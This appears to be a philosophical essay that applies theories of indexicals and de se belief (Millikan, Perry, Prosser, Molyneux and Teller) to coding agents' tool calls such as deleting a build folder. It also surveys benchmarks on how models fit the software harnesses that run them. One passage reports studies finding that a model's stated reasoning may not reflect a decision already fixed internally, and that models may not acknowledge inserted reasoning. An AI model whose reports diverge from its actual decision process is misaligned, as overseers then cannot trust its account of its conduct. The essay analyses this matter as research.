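A shell session can change folders many times in an hour, whereas a worker bee never has to allow for a change of hive. This difference is a reply to anyone who objects that the shell simply starts from where it is, as a bee does, and that nobody calls the bee's dance indexical. A change of folder can also lead to mistakes. When a command hangs, Anthropic's sample code kills the shell and restarts it, which loses the old working directory. If the model then writes a command to delete `./build`, assuming the session is still in the shop's folder, the command may delete the wrong folder or find none.

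A full path, `/home/dev/shop/build`, removes the indexical. The system no longer depends on the session's current folder, because it always starts from the top of its own file system. The same path on another server would lead to another folder, but that difference never matters to a given operating system, so here the machine does play the part of the hive. Other formats add a field for the folder. According to *The Official Codex Prompting Guide* (2026), a blog article about OpenAI's advice to developers, OpenAI recommends a shell tool with a "workdir" parameter, which lets the call specify the folder.

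With either change, the call still doesn't mention who acts, and the deletion goes ahead as before. So the agent did not need the indexical to delete the folder. This supports Millikan only weakly, because defenders of essential indexicals care mostly about "I" and would look for it in the model, not in a file path.

### Inner thought or public sign

Millikan's claim (a) is that there are no indexicals in thought. It allows them in language, so it matters whether a tool call is more like thought or language. The call looks like a public sign because it passes from one program to another, often from a company's servers to a customer's computer, and anyone with access to the logs can read it. But if the agent is the model together with its harness, the call never leaves the agent, and it looks more like a signal from a brain to a hand.

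On this second view, `./build` is an indexical inside an agent, and claim (a) is false of agents like this one. Millikan argued for (a) by saying that a thinker never has to check whose head her self-name is in, but working directories do need checking. She might answer as she does about "here". In her view, "here" expresses the thought that something is close to the thinker, and a thought isn't indexical merely because it is about a relation. This answer would work for `./build` only if nothing had to use the context to find the folder, but the operating system does use it. A defender of Millikan would be safer saying that the call is a message, or that it is internal but not a thought.

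The choice matters much less for the missing executor. Bee dances pass between animals, and "Close the door, please" passes between people, yet both leave out who is to act. Whether to name the actor depends on whether the reader needs that information. Anthropic advises developers to log every command with details that tie it to the original request, such as the end user's identity and the call's identifier. The harness can run `rm -r ./build` without these details, but an auditor comparing the logs of several sessions can't tell from the command alone which folder it deleted or for whom.

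### Rain in Palo Alto and in Z-land

Perry had already written about omissions of this kind in "Thought without Representation" (1986). In his example, his son looks out the window in Palo Alto and says, "It's raining." The remark is true because it is raining in Palo Alto, but no word in it stands for Palo Alto. Perry calls the town an unarticulated constituent of what his son said. If the son had just been on the phone with his brother in another town, and Perry had asked how things were there, the same words would have been about that town's weather.

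Perry also imagines a place called Z-land, whose inhabitants never leave it or think about anywhere else. They have no use for the word "here". They say "It is raining now", and they may even think of rain as something that simply happens at certain times. But what they say and think is true only if it is raining in Z-land. Beñat Esnaola argues that Perry includes the place in the truth conditions of such a thought even though nothing in the thought stands for it, and that some philosophers have misread him as leaving the place open. Millikan treats the hive as Perry treats Z-land.

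In Perry's examples, his son could have added "in Palo Alto", but the Z-landers have no way to add the place and no reason to. In a tool call, the account and the machine are like Palo Alto, since the model could have specified them. The executor is like Z-land because the model has no way to specify it and no reason to.

*The Myth of Unarticulated Constituents* argues that "It's raining" expresses a proposition with no location in it, and that listeners look for a location because they care where the rain is. A similar, neutral view of the tool call would be that it directs only that the folder be deleted, no matter by whom. Suppose a colleague deletes the folder just before the harness runs the command. On the neutral view, the world now matches what the call directed, although `rm` will report an error because there is no such folder. For Millikan, this case would be like the door slammed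 by a draught. If the call has the function of getting this harness to delete the folder, it has not performed that function. Her answer to the neutral view therefore depends on the harness being a consumer in her sense.

### Why Prosser thinks action needs the omission

Perry and Millikan show that an agent can leave itself out of its representations. Prosser (2015), in *Why Are Indexicals Essential?*, argues for the stronger claim that in ordinary human action, some representation must work without relying on any mention of the agent.

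Prosser describes a creature, C, that lives on a line and catches food by shooting out its tongue when a morsel is one metre away. To know when that is, an observer would normally need the positions of both C and the food. C needs only one piece of information. If it uses echoes, for instance, it can respond when the echo returns after a certain delay. C might also see its own reflection, but this would make no difference to its feeding. Prosser calls a representation like C's *first-person redundant*, because including the subject in it would serve no purpose. People use the same shortcut. To reach for a cup, you need to see that it is close and to the left, but you don't need to compare its position with yours.

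Prosser writes R(S, *o*) for a representation that the subject S stands in relation R to an object *o*, and R({S}, *o*) for a first-person redundant representation with the same content. He then argues by regress:

1. To act on *o*, S must represent some relation between herself and *o*.
2. Suppose she has only R₁(S, *o*), for example "the cup is to S's left". Anyone else who wanted S to pick up the cup could be in the same state, so she is no better placed than they are. Like them, she would have to get S to do it, by acting on S.
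3. To act on S, she must represent a relation between herself and S. This will be either R₂({S}, S), which is redundant, or R₂(S, S), which is not.
4. If it is R₂(S, S), she is again no better placed than anyone else and needs a representation of a third relation, R₃, and so on.

The series ends only when she has a redundant representation, so she can't act without one. One can make a similar argument about a harness, although Prosser doesn't discuss machines. Suppose every call had to begin "Agent 7 is to run the following". The harness would have to establish that it served agent 7, and then something would still have to run the command. If that component also had to read a name first, the same problem would return. At some point a system has to run what it receives without first checking who is meant to run it.

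Prosser agrees with Millikan about indexicality, even though he presents his argument as a defence of the essential indexical. He lists her 1990 essay among the earlier challenges to the doctrine and says he agrees with much of what the critics say. In his view, the states that are essential for action are not indexical, and people could do without words like "I" altogether. He thinks we use these words when we are in such states because the rules for the words happen to match the relations that matter for action.

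Prosser's argument also gives claim (c) new support, since Millikan relied largely on bees and soliloquies. But the self can still be represented when the representation is redundant. C's reflection would represent C, even though that representation would be idle. This leaves room for the active self-name of claim (b). Prosser assumes in step 2 that if S thinks of herself by name, she is in no better position to act than anyone else who knows the name. Millikan would deny this of "@RM", because that name is tied to her abilities. Prosser could answer that a name with such a tie already functions as a redundant representation. They would then be describing the same state, and Prosser's argument would mostly restate Millikan's later view, while adding a reason why action requires such states.

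They do differ about what makes such a state special. Prosser points to the subject's epistemic position, and Millikan to the state's function. Redundancy may be necessary for action, as Prosser claims, but a representation also has to be connected to something that acts on it, which only Millikan's answer covers. If an engineer sent C's echo signal to a screen as well as to its tongue, the signal on the screen would still carry only one piece of information, but it wouldn't help C catch food.

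Prosser allows for one possible exception. A god-like creature might have a name for every object and act just by stating how the world is to be, as one can specify a chess move. It might not need to represent where anything is in relation to itself. A model that writes `rm -r /home/dev/shop/build` is in a similar position, because the command gives the folder's full path rather than its location relative to the agent. Prosser suspects that even the god would need some minimal awareness of its own power to bring things about by stating them. In a language model's input, the nearest thing to this awareness is the list of tools. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a study of the text that coding agents send to models, notes that most of this text has a role, such as "user" or "assistant", that indicates whom it represents, but that tool definitions have none. So even the list of tools can leave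 out whose tools they are.

### What "I'll delete the build folder" does

Models often announce what they are about to do. In Anthropic's example, a user asks for a list of Python files, and the reply contains the sentence "I'll list all Python files in the current directory for you" followed by the tool call. The sample harness acts only on the tool calls in the reply. If the model writes "I'll delete the build folder" before `rm -r ./build`, the user learns what is about to happen, but the "I" plays no part in the deletion.

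If the model only announces the deletion and makes no call, the harness treats the announcement as the final message and stops, so the folder is not deleted. This may explain a warning in OpenAI's developer guide not to prompt its coding model for plans, preambles or status updates, because these can make it stop before the task is complete.

The sentence can also affect later calls if the harness sends it back with the rest of the history, though Anthropic's sample follow-up request keeps the call and drops the sentence. Several recent experiments have removed or altered earlier text to test how much it matters.

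In *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) deleted parts of the earlier reasoning from runs of the model Kimi-K3. At each point they sampled sixteen next actions with the original history and sixteen with the shortened one. Deleting all the earlier reasoning shifted the next action significantly in 25.0% of turns on a software benchmark and 37.9% on a benchmark of general tool use. When they deleted only text that another model had marked as waste, which includes narrating an action just before performing it, the figures were 3.0% and 10.5%. Their test would flag about 5% of turns by chance, so on the software tasks this text hardly mattered from one turn to the next. However, when they deleted the marked text after the first turn of the general tasks, the share of tasks solved fell from 75.3% to 65.6%.

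Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, used a task much closer to the build folder. Their agents had to move unlocked files into an archive and leave locked ones alone, while background events kept locking and unlocking files. The history of events and commands stayed in the input throughout. One model, Qwen3-8B, broke the rule in 22.8% of its attempts when it wrote only commands and in about 2% when it reasoned before each one. Keeping the earlier reasoning as well made almost no difference in short runs but helped in longer ones. When the model didn't reason again before a command, its old notes were useful until they went out of date. In 75 cases a file became locked after a note had correctly described it as unlocked, and the model moved the file in 31 of them, compared with 10 when the note was missing.

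They also swapped the reasoning between two histories that differed only in whether a certain file was locked. Across 114 pairs, Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file when it had its own reasoning, but it moved the file in 43 when given the reasoning written for the unlocked history. A string of dots as long as the reasoning gave no benefit, so the effect depended on what the text said. A model's reasoning can therefore guide its later commands even though the harness never executes that reasoning.

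But an announcement may only report a decision that the model has already reached. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, interrupted a model at many points while it reasoned about its next step through a grid, and forced it to choose. In the 753 decisions where the reasoning also stated the choice explicitly, the model's preferred move had settled before that statement in all but about one case in a thousand, typically some 500 tokens earlier. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) found that a simple classifier could use a model's internal activity, before the model had written any reasoning, to predict whether it would call a tool. The classifier was right more than 90% of the time in all four tests. So an announcement such as "I'll delete the build folder" may do little to produce the call that follows it, and may matter mainly as a record for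 later turns.

These experiments concern whole passages, and the word "I" may have made no difference in any of them. Two papers give hints about the pronoun itself. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted a first-person resolution into DeepSeek-R1's reasoning to leave Abraham Lincoln out of a list. The inserted text called this "my own decision", and the model later did too, though it may only have been repeating the phrase. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) describes a pattern of internal activity that responds to "I" in phrases such as "I need to" and "I should". The pattern also responds to "First, I should consider the activity of the wild yeast" with no reasoning around it, so it seems to track a form of words rather than a self.

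A direct test would change only the pronoun. One group of runs would keep "I'll delete the build folder" in the history. The other would replace it with "Deleting the build folder now", which leaves out the agent just as "And now to bed" does. If claim (c) holds for these agents, the later calls should be the same in both groups.

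## One model in several harnesses, and whether a harness is a consumer

If `rm -r ./build` has the function of getting a particular harness to delete the folder, that harness must be a consumer in Millikan's sense, a system whose job is to act on such calls. Her account of the bee dance suggests four tests:

- guidance: do differences in the model's output make corresponding differences to what the harness does?
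- function: is acting on the output what the harness is for?
- success: does the harness do its job only if it brings about what the output directs?
- fit: did some process shape the model and the harness to suit each other?

Millikan combines these conditions in one account and applies it to organisms. Using them as separate tests for software extends her view.

### Guidance and function

A harness easily passes the test of guidance, because its actions depend on what the model writes. If the model writes `./dist` instead of `./build` in a delete command, the harness deletes a different folder. A paper shredder fails the test because it shreds every page the same way, whatever is written on it. Anthropic's sample harness ignores the sentences around the tool calls, so it is at most a consumer of the calls themselves. The shell, which counts here as part of the harness, carries out most of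 the response to a command.

Millikan's derived functions explain how a harness can have functions even though software doesn't inherit genes. An engineer's intention to write a program that runs tool calls has the function of guiding the engineer until the program exists. The program is the means by which the intention performs this function, so running tool calls is the program's derived function. The program has this function before anyone runs it, just as a new belief has its function before anyone acts on it. A new harness has no history of its own, so its function depends on the very long history of the human ability to form and carry out intentions.

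Other philosophers also count design as a source of functions. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, suggest that language models go through at least as much selection as other artefacts, because their makers choose among many designs. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, follow the philosopher Nicholas Shea in accepting evolution, learning and design as sources.

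Harnesses can also acquire functions by being copied, as hearts do. Developers reuse harness code that works and abandon code that doesn't, and sometimes software makes that selection. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a method that evolves harness code automatically. Without changing the model, this method raised the share of tasks GPT-5.4 solved on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, from 69.7% to 77.0%. If the method keeps a piece of code because earlier versions of the harness that contained it solved more tasks, that code has a proper function by Millikan's basic definition.

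Millikan's theory doesn't treat a function as second-rate because it comes from an engineer's intention and so depends on a human mind. A callus also gets its function from the mechanism that makes it, and the engineer's intention ultimately gets its own function from natural selection. Conflicting intentions are a harder case. Anthropic's sample harness is for running commands, but its safety check would block `rm`. The harness can still be for running commands, just as a bee's wings are still for flying when the bee stays in during a storm.

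The test of function excludes some cases that look like tool calls from outside. Suppose you copy a chatbot's tutorial on tidying a disk and accidentally paste it into a terminal. The shell runs one of the lines and deletes a folder. The line has the same effect as a tool call, but its function was to inform a reader, not to direct the shell. On the causal reading of Millikan, the line and the call have the same role, whereas on the consumer reading only the call has the role of directing the shell.

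### When there is no folder to delete

The test of success is less straightforward. Suppose the model calls for the deletion of `./build` and no such folder exists. The shell reports an error, the harness returns it to the model, and every program has worked as designed. If the harness's whole function were to run a command and return the result, it would fail the test, because it would perform that function whether or not any folder disappeared.

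But a bee that follows a dance to an empty patch has also flown perfectly well, even though it hasn't found the nectar that explains why bees follow dances. Functions often come in series. A harness runs the command, thereby deletes the folder, and thereby helps the user finish a task. Nobody would keep a harness that ran commands flawlessly if the commands never changed anything. So when the harness returns the error and the folder is still there, it has performed only the first of its functions.

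By Millikan's principle that a representation must vary with what it represents, the call's directive content stops at the deletion of the folder. The user's satisfaction is also something the harness is for, but no part of the call varies with it as the path varies with the folder. By the same principle, the call may also have a little descriptive content, because the harness can delete a folder at a path only if there is one there.

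### What changing the harness can show

A honey bee in a hive whose dancers used a different code would fly to the wrong places. If a model and its harness fit each other as a bee and its own hive's dancers do, the model should do worse in other harnesses. But a worse result isn't enough to show fit, because some harnesses may be better than others for every model. A harness that helps one model and hinders another would be evidence of fit.

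Zhang, Xu and colleagues use a formula that separates these possibilities. Write B(M, H) for the score of model M in harness H, and E for an average. The variance of the scores then has three parts:

- Var(B) = Var_M(E_H[B]) + Var_H(E_M[B]) + interaction

Var_M(E_H[B]) measures how much the models differ after averaging each model's scores over the harnesses. Var_H(E_M[B]) measures how much the harnesses differ after averaging over the models. The remaining variance is the interaction, where fit between model and harness would appear. It is large when the best harness changes from model to model.

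The largest reported gaps between harnesses come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents that Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, a small collection of programming problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% in the harness SWE-Agent and 34% in the harness HAL Generalist. GPT-5 solved 46% in SWE-Agent and 12% in HAL Generalist. The two models come from rival companies, yet both scored 34 points higher in SWE-Agent, which suggests that SWE-Agent was simply better at this kind of work.

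Their experiment supports the same conclusion. They ran GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 in three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice each. The minimal harness had no retries or checks. The intermediate one retried failed tool calls and compressed the model's input, and the fullest also checked each step and could return to an earlier state. Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within one harness moved it by only 2.5 to 5. But every model improved with each fuller harness. The formula attributes about 88% of the variance in their nine average scores to the harness, 3% to the model and less than 10% to the interaction. So the experiment shows that a better harness helps but gives little evidence about fit.

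Other experiments found much smaller effects. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 48%, 50% and 50%, and MiniMax M2.5 solved 38%, 46% and 46%. With so few tasks, most of these differences could be due to chance. The harnesses differed far more in token use, with OpenCode using about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose.

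The kinds of failure also depended on the harness. In Goose, both models failed most often by stopping when they were stuck. They finished with plausible but wrong solutions only in OpenHands-SDK, the third harness, where one model did so six times and the other eight. The two models failed in similar ways within each harness, so this difference too comes from the harness and not from how well a particular model suits it.

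*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) ran the largest of these comparisons, with three models in three harnesses on 642 programming tasks. GLM-5.3's score differed by 0.9 points between its best and worst harnesses, Kimi K3's by 1.7 and Inkling's by 7.5. The harness accounted for 0.29% of the variance in whether a run solved its task, the model for 2.65%, the interaction between the two for 0.36% and the task for 31.7%. The remaining 65% was variation from run to run.

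### Why the results disagree

Part of the disagreement is about what the percentages measure. Dan and colleagues divide up the variance of single runs, each of which either solves its task or doesn't. Most of this variance comes from the difficulty of the task and from chance, and averaging over hundreds of runs removes most of it. Suppose two harnesses have the same number of runs, an average success rate of *p* and a difference of *d* between their rates. The harness then explains this share of the variance:

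- *d*² / 4*p*(1 − *p*)

If *p* is 50%, a gap of 10 points explains only 1% of the variance. Even the 34-point gap for Claude Sonnet 4.5 explains only about 12%. By the same kind of calculation, the three harnesses that Zhang, Xu and colleagues built explain about 0.7%, although the harness mattered much more than the model in their experiment. A figure of 0.29% therefore doesn't show that harnesses are unimportant.

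The choice of models and harnesses also matters. Zhang, Xu and colleagues picked models with similar scores and designed their harnesses to differ. Dan and colleagues compared three working products, and one of the models was clearly weaker than the other two. The scores in their study were also between 84% and 98%, which left the better models little room to improve in any harness.

In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran ten models of different strengths on three benchmarks of different difficulty, both in a simple harness, mini-SWE-agent, and in the more elaborate OpenCode. On SWE-bench Pro, where the agent repairs a known fault, OpenCode's advantage shrank from about 6 points for the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 for the strongest. It was only 0.6 points for the strongest DeepSeek model, less than for some of the weaker DeepSeek models. The pattern reversed on ProgramBench,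 where the agent has to write a whole program from scratch, and only the newest models consistently did better in OpenCode. The measured effect of the harness will therefore be small in a study of strong models on routine repairs, but may be large if the work is open-ended.

The clearest interaction comes from Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *SciWorkBench*, who tested agents on 98 tasks in data analysis and other scientific work. They ran four models in both Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, and Codex, OpenAI's. Another model graded the results against criteria from experts, on a scale up to 100:

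| Model | Claude Code | Codex | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 47.0 | 32.9 | +14.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 47.4 | 40.8 | +6.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22.1 | 37.6 | −15.5 |
| Seed2.1 Pro | 32.0 | 37.6 | −5.6 |
| Average | 37.1 | 37.2 | −0.1 |

Average scores were the same in the two harnesses, but GLM-5.3-Flash did much better in Claude Code and Gemini 3.5 Flash did much better in Codex. The interaction between model and harness accounts for more than half of the variance among the eight scores. GLM-5.3-Flash and Kimi K3 did better in Claude Code in each of three groups of sciences, and Gemini 3.5 Flash did better in Codex in all three, so the result probably isn't due to just a few tasks.

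### Models at home and away

An interaction shows that a model and a harness suit each other now, but Millikan's test also requires that something shaped them to do so. GLM-5.3-Flash may happen to suit Claude Code, just as a key may happen to open a lock it wasn't made for.

Some models have scored higher in their own makers' harnesses, which looks like a sign of such a history, but these harnesses might be better for any model. Zhang, Xu and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of SWE-bench Pro in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. Grok 4 solved 58.6% of SWE-bench Verified in SWE-agent and between 72% and 75% in a harness from its maker, xAI. However, Hu and colleagues found that Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, neither of which comes from Anthropic, also got their best ProgramBench scores in Claude Code, 52.3 and 52.8, compared with 42.9 and 45.1 in mini-SWE-agent.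 Zhang, Han and colleagues ran Claude and GPT models only in their own makers' harnesses, so their experiment can't show how much these models' scores would drop in other harnesses.

Adapting a harness to a model may also produce fit. According to Zhang, Xu and colleagues, the software company LangChain raised a model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 52.8% to 66.5% by adjusting its harness, and another model scored lower with the adjusted harness. The difference between the two models' scores might be due to fit, or the other model might just have been weaker.

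The most direct test would be to train copies of one model in different harnesses and then swap the harnesses, but none of these experiments did this. If training produces fit, each copy should do better in the harness it trained in, and it should sometimes write calls in the wrong format in the other harness. Zhang, Xu and colleagues suggest measuring the share of outputs that a harness can read without repair, which would detect such errors, but they leave this for future work.

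For now, the best evidence of a shared history comes from documentation rather than an experiment. Anthropic built the format of its bash calls into its models, and developers write their programs to match it, so the model and the program each need the other to run commands. This comes close to Millikan's condition, though with one company's decisions in place of natural selection.

A harness writes the model's input and acts on its output, so swapping harnesses changes both. When Hu and colleagues added a component to mini-SWE-agent that only shortened the model's input, the scores on ProgramBench fell by 4.9 and 3.9 points. A clean test of the consumer would keep the input the same and change only what happens to the model's calls.

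These experiments also can't show whether a model represents itself, because they count solved tasks, and a model with an inner name for itself could fit a harness as well as a model without one. Similarly, bees and their dances fit each other well, but this doesn't settle whether a bee can represent itself.

### What the model has the function of doing

In Millikan's theory, the producer (here, the model) must also have the function of producing signs that match the world. Philosophers disagree about whether training gives a language model any function that concerns the world.

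Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a language model's proximate function, predicting the next token, from its ultimate functions. A prediction is right if it matches the text, whether or not the text is true. Later training can add an ultimate function that concerns the world. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank a model's answers by standards that usually include truthfulness. Developers train a second model to predict these rankings, then adjust the language model to produce answers that the second model predicts people would rank highly. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the language model thereby acquires the function of stating facts correctly, so a false answer is a failure by its own standard. More tentatively, they think a few worked examples in the input, or many records of a game in the training text, could set such standards without later training.

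Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, agrees that predicting text isn't enough. A model could learn to predict an artificial language whose words referred to nothing. But he doubts that later training makes the difference, because it is a relatively small adjustment and the abilities that make people ask whether models mean anything come mostly from the earlier stage. Even without fine-tuning, for example, GPT-3 outperformed older models on a range of tasks, though some of those models had been fine-tuned.

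This reply is weak under Millikan's theory. A trait's function depends on why it persists, not on how much it contributes to an impressive performance, and a small mutation can give an organism a new function. The fact that prompts a question also need not be the fact that answers it. The reply is even weaker for tool calls, because a model's tendency to write calls in its maker's format presumably comes from later training.

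Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, hold that even training to predict text can give a network functions that concern the world. Training keeps the settings that reduce prediction errors, much as natural selection keeps traits that help organisms survive. Mutations are random, while training adjusts a network in a chosen direction, but Goldstein and Levinstein see no reason why this difference should matter for function. Keeping track of the world can help a network predict text about it, and when it does, training selects for keeping track.

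Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small model that researchers trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Another program could classify each square as black, white or empty from the model's internal activity, with an error rate of 1.7%. When the researchers altered that activity to correspond to a different board, the model's predicted moves changed to fit that board. This also answers the argument from a meaningless language. Such a language shows that prediction doesn't always require tracking anything beyond the text, but predicting Othello moves apparently did require it.

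Neither side's argument establishes that a tool call has the right kind of function. The problem arises in SayCan, a 2022 robot system whose language model answered requests such as "bring me an apple" with a list of steps ("find an apple", "pick up the apple") that the robot carried out. Coelho Mollo and Millière deny that this connected the model's words to the world, because nobody had trained the model on whether the robot succeeded. They contrast it with an agent in a virtual world that heard "This is a dax" when it looked at an unfamiliar object, and then received rewards for picking up a dax when told to.

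So on their view, a harness that carries out a model's output doesn't by itself give the model functions that concern the world. But they were asking mainly about statements of fact. They note that SayCan's steps were goals, which the robot satisfied by changing the world, and they leave open whether satisfying goals could provide a different kind of standard. Millikan's directives have this kind of standard. In a later blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière observe that developers now more often build models into systems that use tools. If developers train a coding model on whether its commands lead to working programs, its calls are more like the agent's handling of the dax than like SayCan's lists.

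Content might also come from a source that doesn't depend on how anyone trained the model. Grindrod thinks a model's words can have meaning because they belong to a public language. On Millikan's theory, a word or grammatical form survives because speakers and hearers both gain from the usual response to it. Imperatives, for example, survive because hearers often comply. Grindrod argues that a model reproduces words partly because of these functions, since its training made it sensitive to where and why people had used those words.

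The command `rm` fits this description well. People have typed it for decades because shells respond by removing files, and programmers keep building shells that respond to it because people type it. A model that writes `rm` continues this history, with the shell in the place of the hearer. The shell's designers built it for the command language, not for any particular model, which may be one reason why changing the harness sometimes matters so little. In the comparison by Dan and colleagues, mini-SWE-agent offered only bash, and GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 did about as well in it as in harnesses with more specialised tools. But if convention alone gives the call its content, the call is more like "Close the door, please" than like an intention to close the door, so it is weaker evidence about claim (c), which concerns intentions.

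### Later layers, the transcript and the user

The harness is one candidate for the role of consumer, but some other candidates are inside the model. A language model processes text in layers, each of which uses the activity of the one before. In Othello-GPT, changing the activity that corresponded to the board changed the model's moves, so later layers must have been using that activity. Landau and Keren hold that what a state represents depends partly on the downstream systems that use it, and they recommend finding those systems by tracing the mechanisms inside a model.

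Later layers are good candidates for consumers of internal activity, but they can't be the main consumers of a finished tool call, which doesn't exist until the model has produced the call's last token. The model uses the beginning of a call while writing the rest, but that use doesn't delete the folder.

Later layers matter for locating the agent's intention. The classifiers predicted tool calls before the model had written any reasoning, which suggests that something like a decision may already exist in its internal activity. If that activity is the intention, its immediate consumers are the layers that turn it into text, and the harness comes later. Claim (c) would then be about the activity. The call has no part that stands for the executor, but the internal state might still have one, just as a person who says "Close the door" may have a fuller thought than the words express.

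The model also consumes its own calls later, when the harness returns them in the transcript. By then the folder is gone, and the call serves as a record of what the agent did, like Anscombe's grocery list after the shopping. So the harness and the model can both be consumers of the same text, which can be directive for one and descriptive for the other. The two uses can also fail separately. If the harness had blocked the deletion but left its refusal out of the transcript, the model's next call might depend on a false record, even though the original directive contained nothing false.

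Benefiting from a signal doesn't make someone its consumer, so the human user isn't a consumer of the call just because people write harnesses and pay for models to get things done for users. Beekeepers maintain hives for the honey, and they might even breed bees that dance more accurately, but the bees in the hive are still the ones that use the dance to find nectar. A user may also read the call, and when the harness asks for approval, the user becomes a second consumer whose job is to decide whether the call should run. When a chatbot without a harness suggests a command and the user types it, the user is the only one who acts on it.

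### Whether a parser only triggers actions

Someone might object that a parser isn't the kind of thing that can use a representation. It checks whether text matches a pattern, and a match triggers an action, as pressing a doorbell triggers a ring. Nothing in the harness understands what a folder is or why anyone would want to delete one.

Muscle fibres also contract in response to nerve signals without understanding them, and this doesn't mean that intentions to move have no consumers. Millikan's theory couldn't require consumers to understand what they consume, because it aims to explain how understanding arises from simpler systems. The parts of a bacterium that respond to its internal magnets count as consumers although they know nothing about oxygen.

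The shell also does more than the comparison with a doorbell suggests. A doorbell has one response, while the shell builds its response from the parts of the command and can carry out combinations that nobody has typed before. In this respect it is more like a motor system than a single muscle. To carry out an intention to reach for a cup, a motor system has to produce different contractions depending on where the arm is. Likewise, the shell finds a different folder for `./build` depending on the session's current directory.

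Unlike a muscle, which normally takes its signals from one nervous system for its whole life, a harness can run calls from different models at different times. When several agents use it at once, it may have to identify which one sent a call before it can act.

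## A robot with two output channels, and agents that share a harness

When several agents share a harness, something has to determine which of them should act on a given piece of text. In *Modeling De Se Belief*, Molyneux and Teller describe an imaginary robot that faces a small version of this problem. They ask how an engineer could build a robot that behaves as if it had *de se* beliefs. They admit that their design is far too simple to be a theory of the human mind, but every step in it is visible.

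### The robot's files

The robot keeps a file on each thing it comes across, with a label such as "John Perry" or "man in the loud shirt". Each file lists the robot's beliefs about the thing in one part and its objectives concerning the thing in another. When the robot comes to believe that two files are about the same thing, it links them, and whatever is in one then counts as being in the other.

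One file has the label "Designated Agent". It is in fact about the robot, but the label doesn't tell the robot so. The file is special because of what happens when the robot finishes reasoning about what to do. Its reasoning always ends in a conclusion of this form:

- instruct agent *A* to do *B*

The robot then checks whether *A*'s file is linked to the Designated Agent file. If it is, the robot sends the instruction inward on channel 1 and carries it out. If it isn't, the robot sends the instruction out on channel 2, a public address system, and someone else has to act on it.

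With the robot in Perry's place in the supermarket, the model works like this:

1. The robot finds the trail of sugar and opens a file labeled "Messy Shopper". It enters "is making a mess" as a belief and "patch own sack" as an objective for that shopper.
2. It concludes that it should instruct the Messy Shopper to patch the sack. There is no link to the Designated Agent file, so it broadcasts the instruction, and nobody patches anything.
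3. In a mirror it sees a man in a loud shirt with a leaking sack. It opens a file on him and links this file to "Messy Shopper".
4. To find out who the man is, it sends itself the instruction to wave an arm. The man in the mirror waves, so the robot links his file to the Designated Agent file.
5. All three files now count as one. The instruction to patch the sack goes inward, and the robot patches it.

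The link in step 4 changes a belief and an objective together. The robot now believes that the Designated Agent is making a mess and aims to get the Designated Agent to patch the sack. Molyneux and Teller therefore think it is too simple to say that a new belief causes the action. The more immediate cause is the new objective, which comes from the link rather than from the belief.

In their other case, Perry is a clerk who sends out the winnings for a lottery. He learns that a Mr. Perry has won, doesn't realize that he is the winner, and mails the money to the address on record. So he does something for himself without any *de se* belief about the winner. If he had known, he would have mailed the same money to the same address, but Molyneux and Teller count that as a different kind of act, because paying oneself is on the face of it selfish and paying a stranger is not.

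The clerk's instruction to mail the money goes inward in both versions under the model's rules, because mailing winnings is his job no matter who wins. Linking "Mr. Perry" to the Designated Agent changes only whom he thinks he is paying. Unlike the robot in the supermarket, which didn't know who had to act, the clerk doesn't know who benefits. This limits claim (c), that most intentions don't represent the thinker. An intention may be able to leave out the person who acts, but an intention to pay oneself must still represent the payee, because the payee could have been someone else.

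### What makes a belief *de se*

Molyneux and Teller think the robot's belief counts as *de se* because of its connection to the inward channel. They reject the reverse explanation, that the belief triggers action because it is *de se*. They criticise Lewis for analysing *de se* belief as "self-ascription" of a property without explaining what it takes to ascribe a property to oneself.

They also consider whether the same criticism applies to them, since "instructions to the Designated Agent go inward" could be another way of saying that *de se* beliefs trigger action. They reply that the model also specifies what the file is connected to. It shows how the robot can lack the belief or acquire it by waving an arm, and how the belief then combines with everything else in the linked files. This reply works as long as the model isn't meant to explain representation in general, since it assumes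 that a file labeled "Messy Shopper" is about a shopper.

The Designated Agent file closely resembles Millikan's active self-name. Both are special because they are tied to action, and neither needs an indexical meaning. Linking files also plays the role that identifying what a thought is about plays in her account. But Molyneux and Teller define the file's role by the robot's present wiring, so a robot could have *de se* beliefs soon after it was assembled. For Millikan, the wiring must also have the function of connecting the name with action, which it can get from a designer's intentions but not from an accident.

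The robot also seems to conflict with claim (c), because every conclusion it reaches includes a term for whoever is to act. But the robot needs that term only until it has chosen a channel. The mechanism that moves the arm needs only the command "wave", without a name. The two claims can therefore both be true of one system, at different stages. The robot's reasoning includes an active self-name, as claim (b) requires, while the commands to its limbs leave the robot out, as claim (c) suggests.

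Perry's later view is similar. In a 2011 essay that Molyneux and Teller quote, he no longer thinks that explaining action requires the first person. He writes that it requires "the function that the first person performs", which a proper name can perform too. Perry's example is a child, Eloise, who refers to herself by name, and Molyneux and Teller add Tarzan, who says "Tarzan hungry!" They point out that "Tarzan" isn't an indexical here, because Tarzan takes it to refer to him even when other people say it. Perry also describes a "self-notion", a file that collects what a person learns from feeling hungry or sensing their own limbs, and that motivates the actions they perform on themselves.

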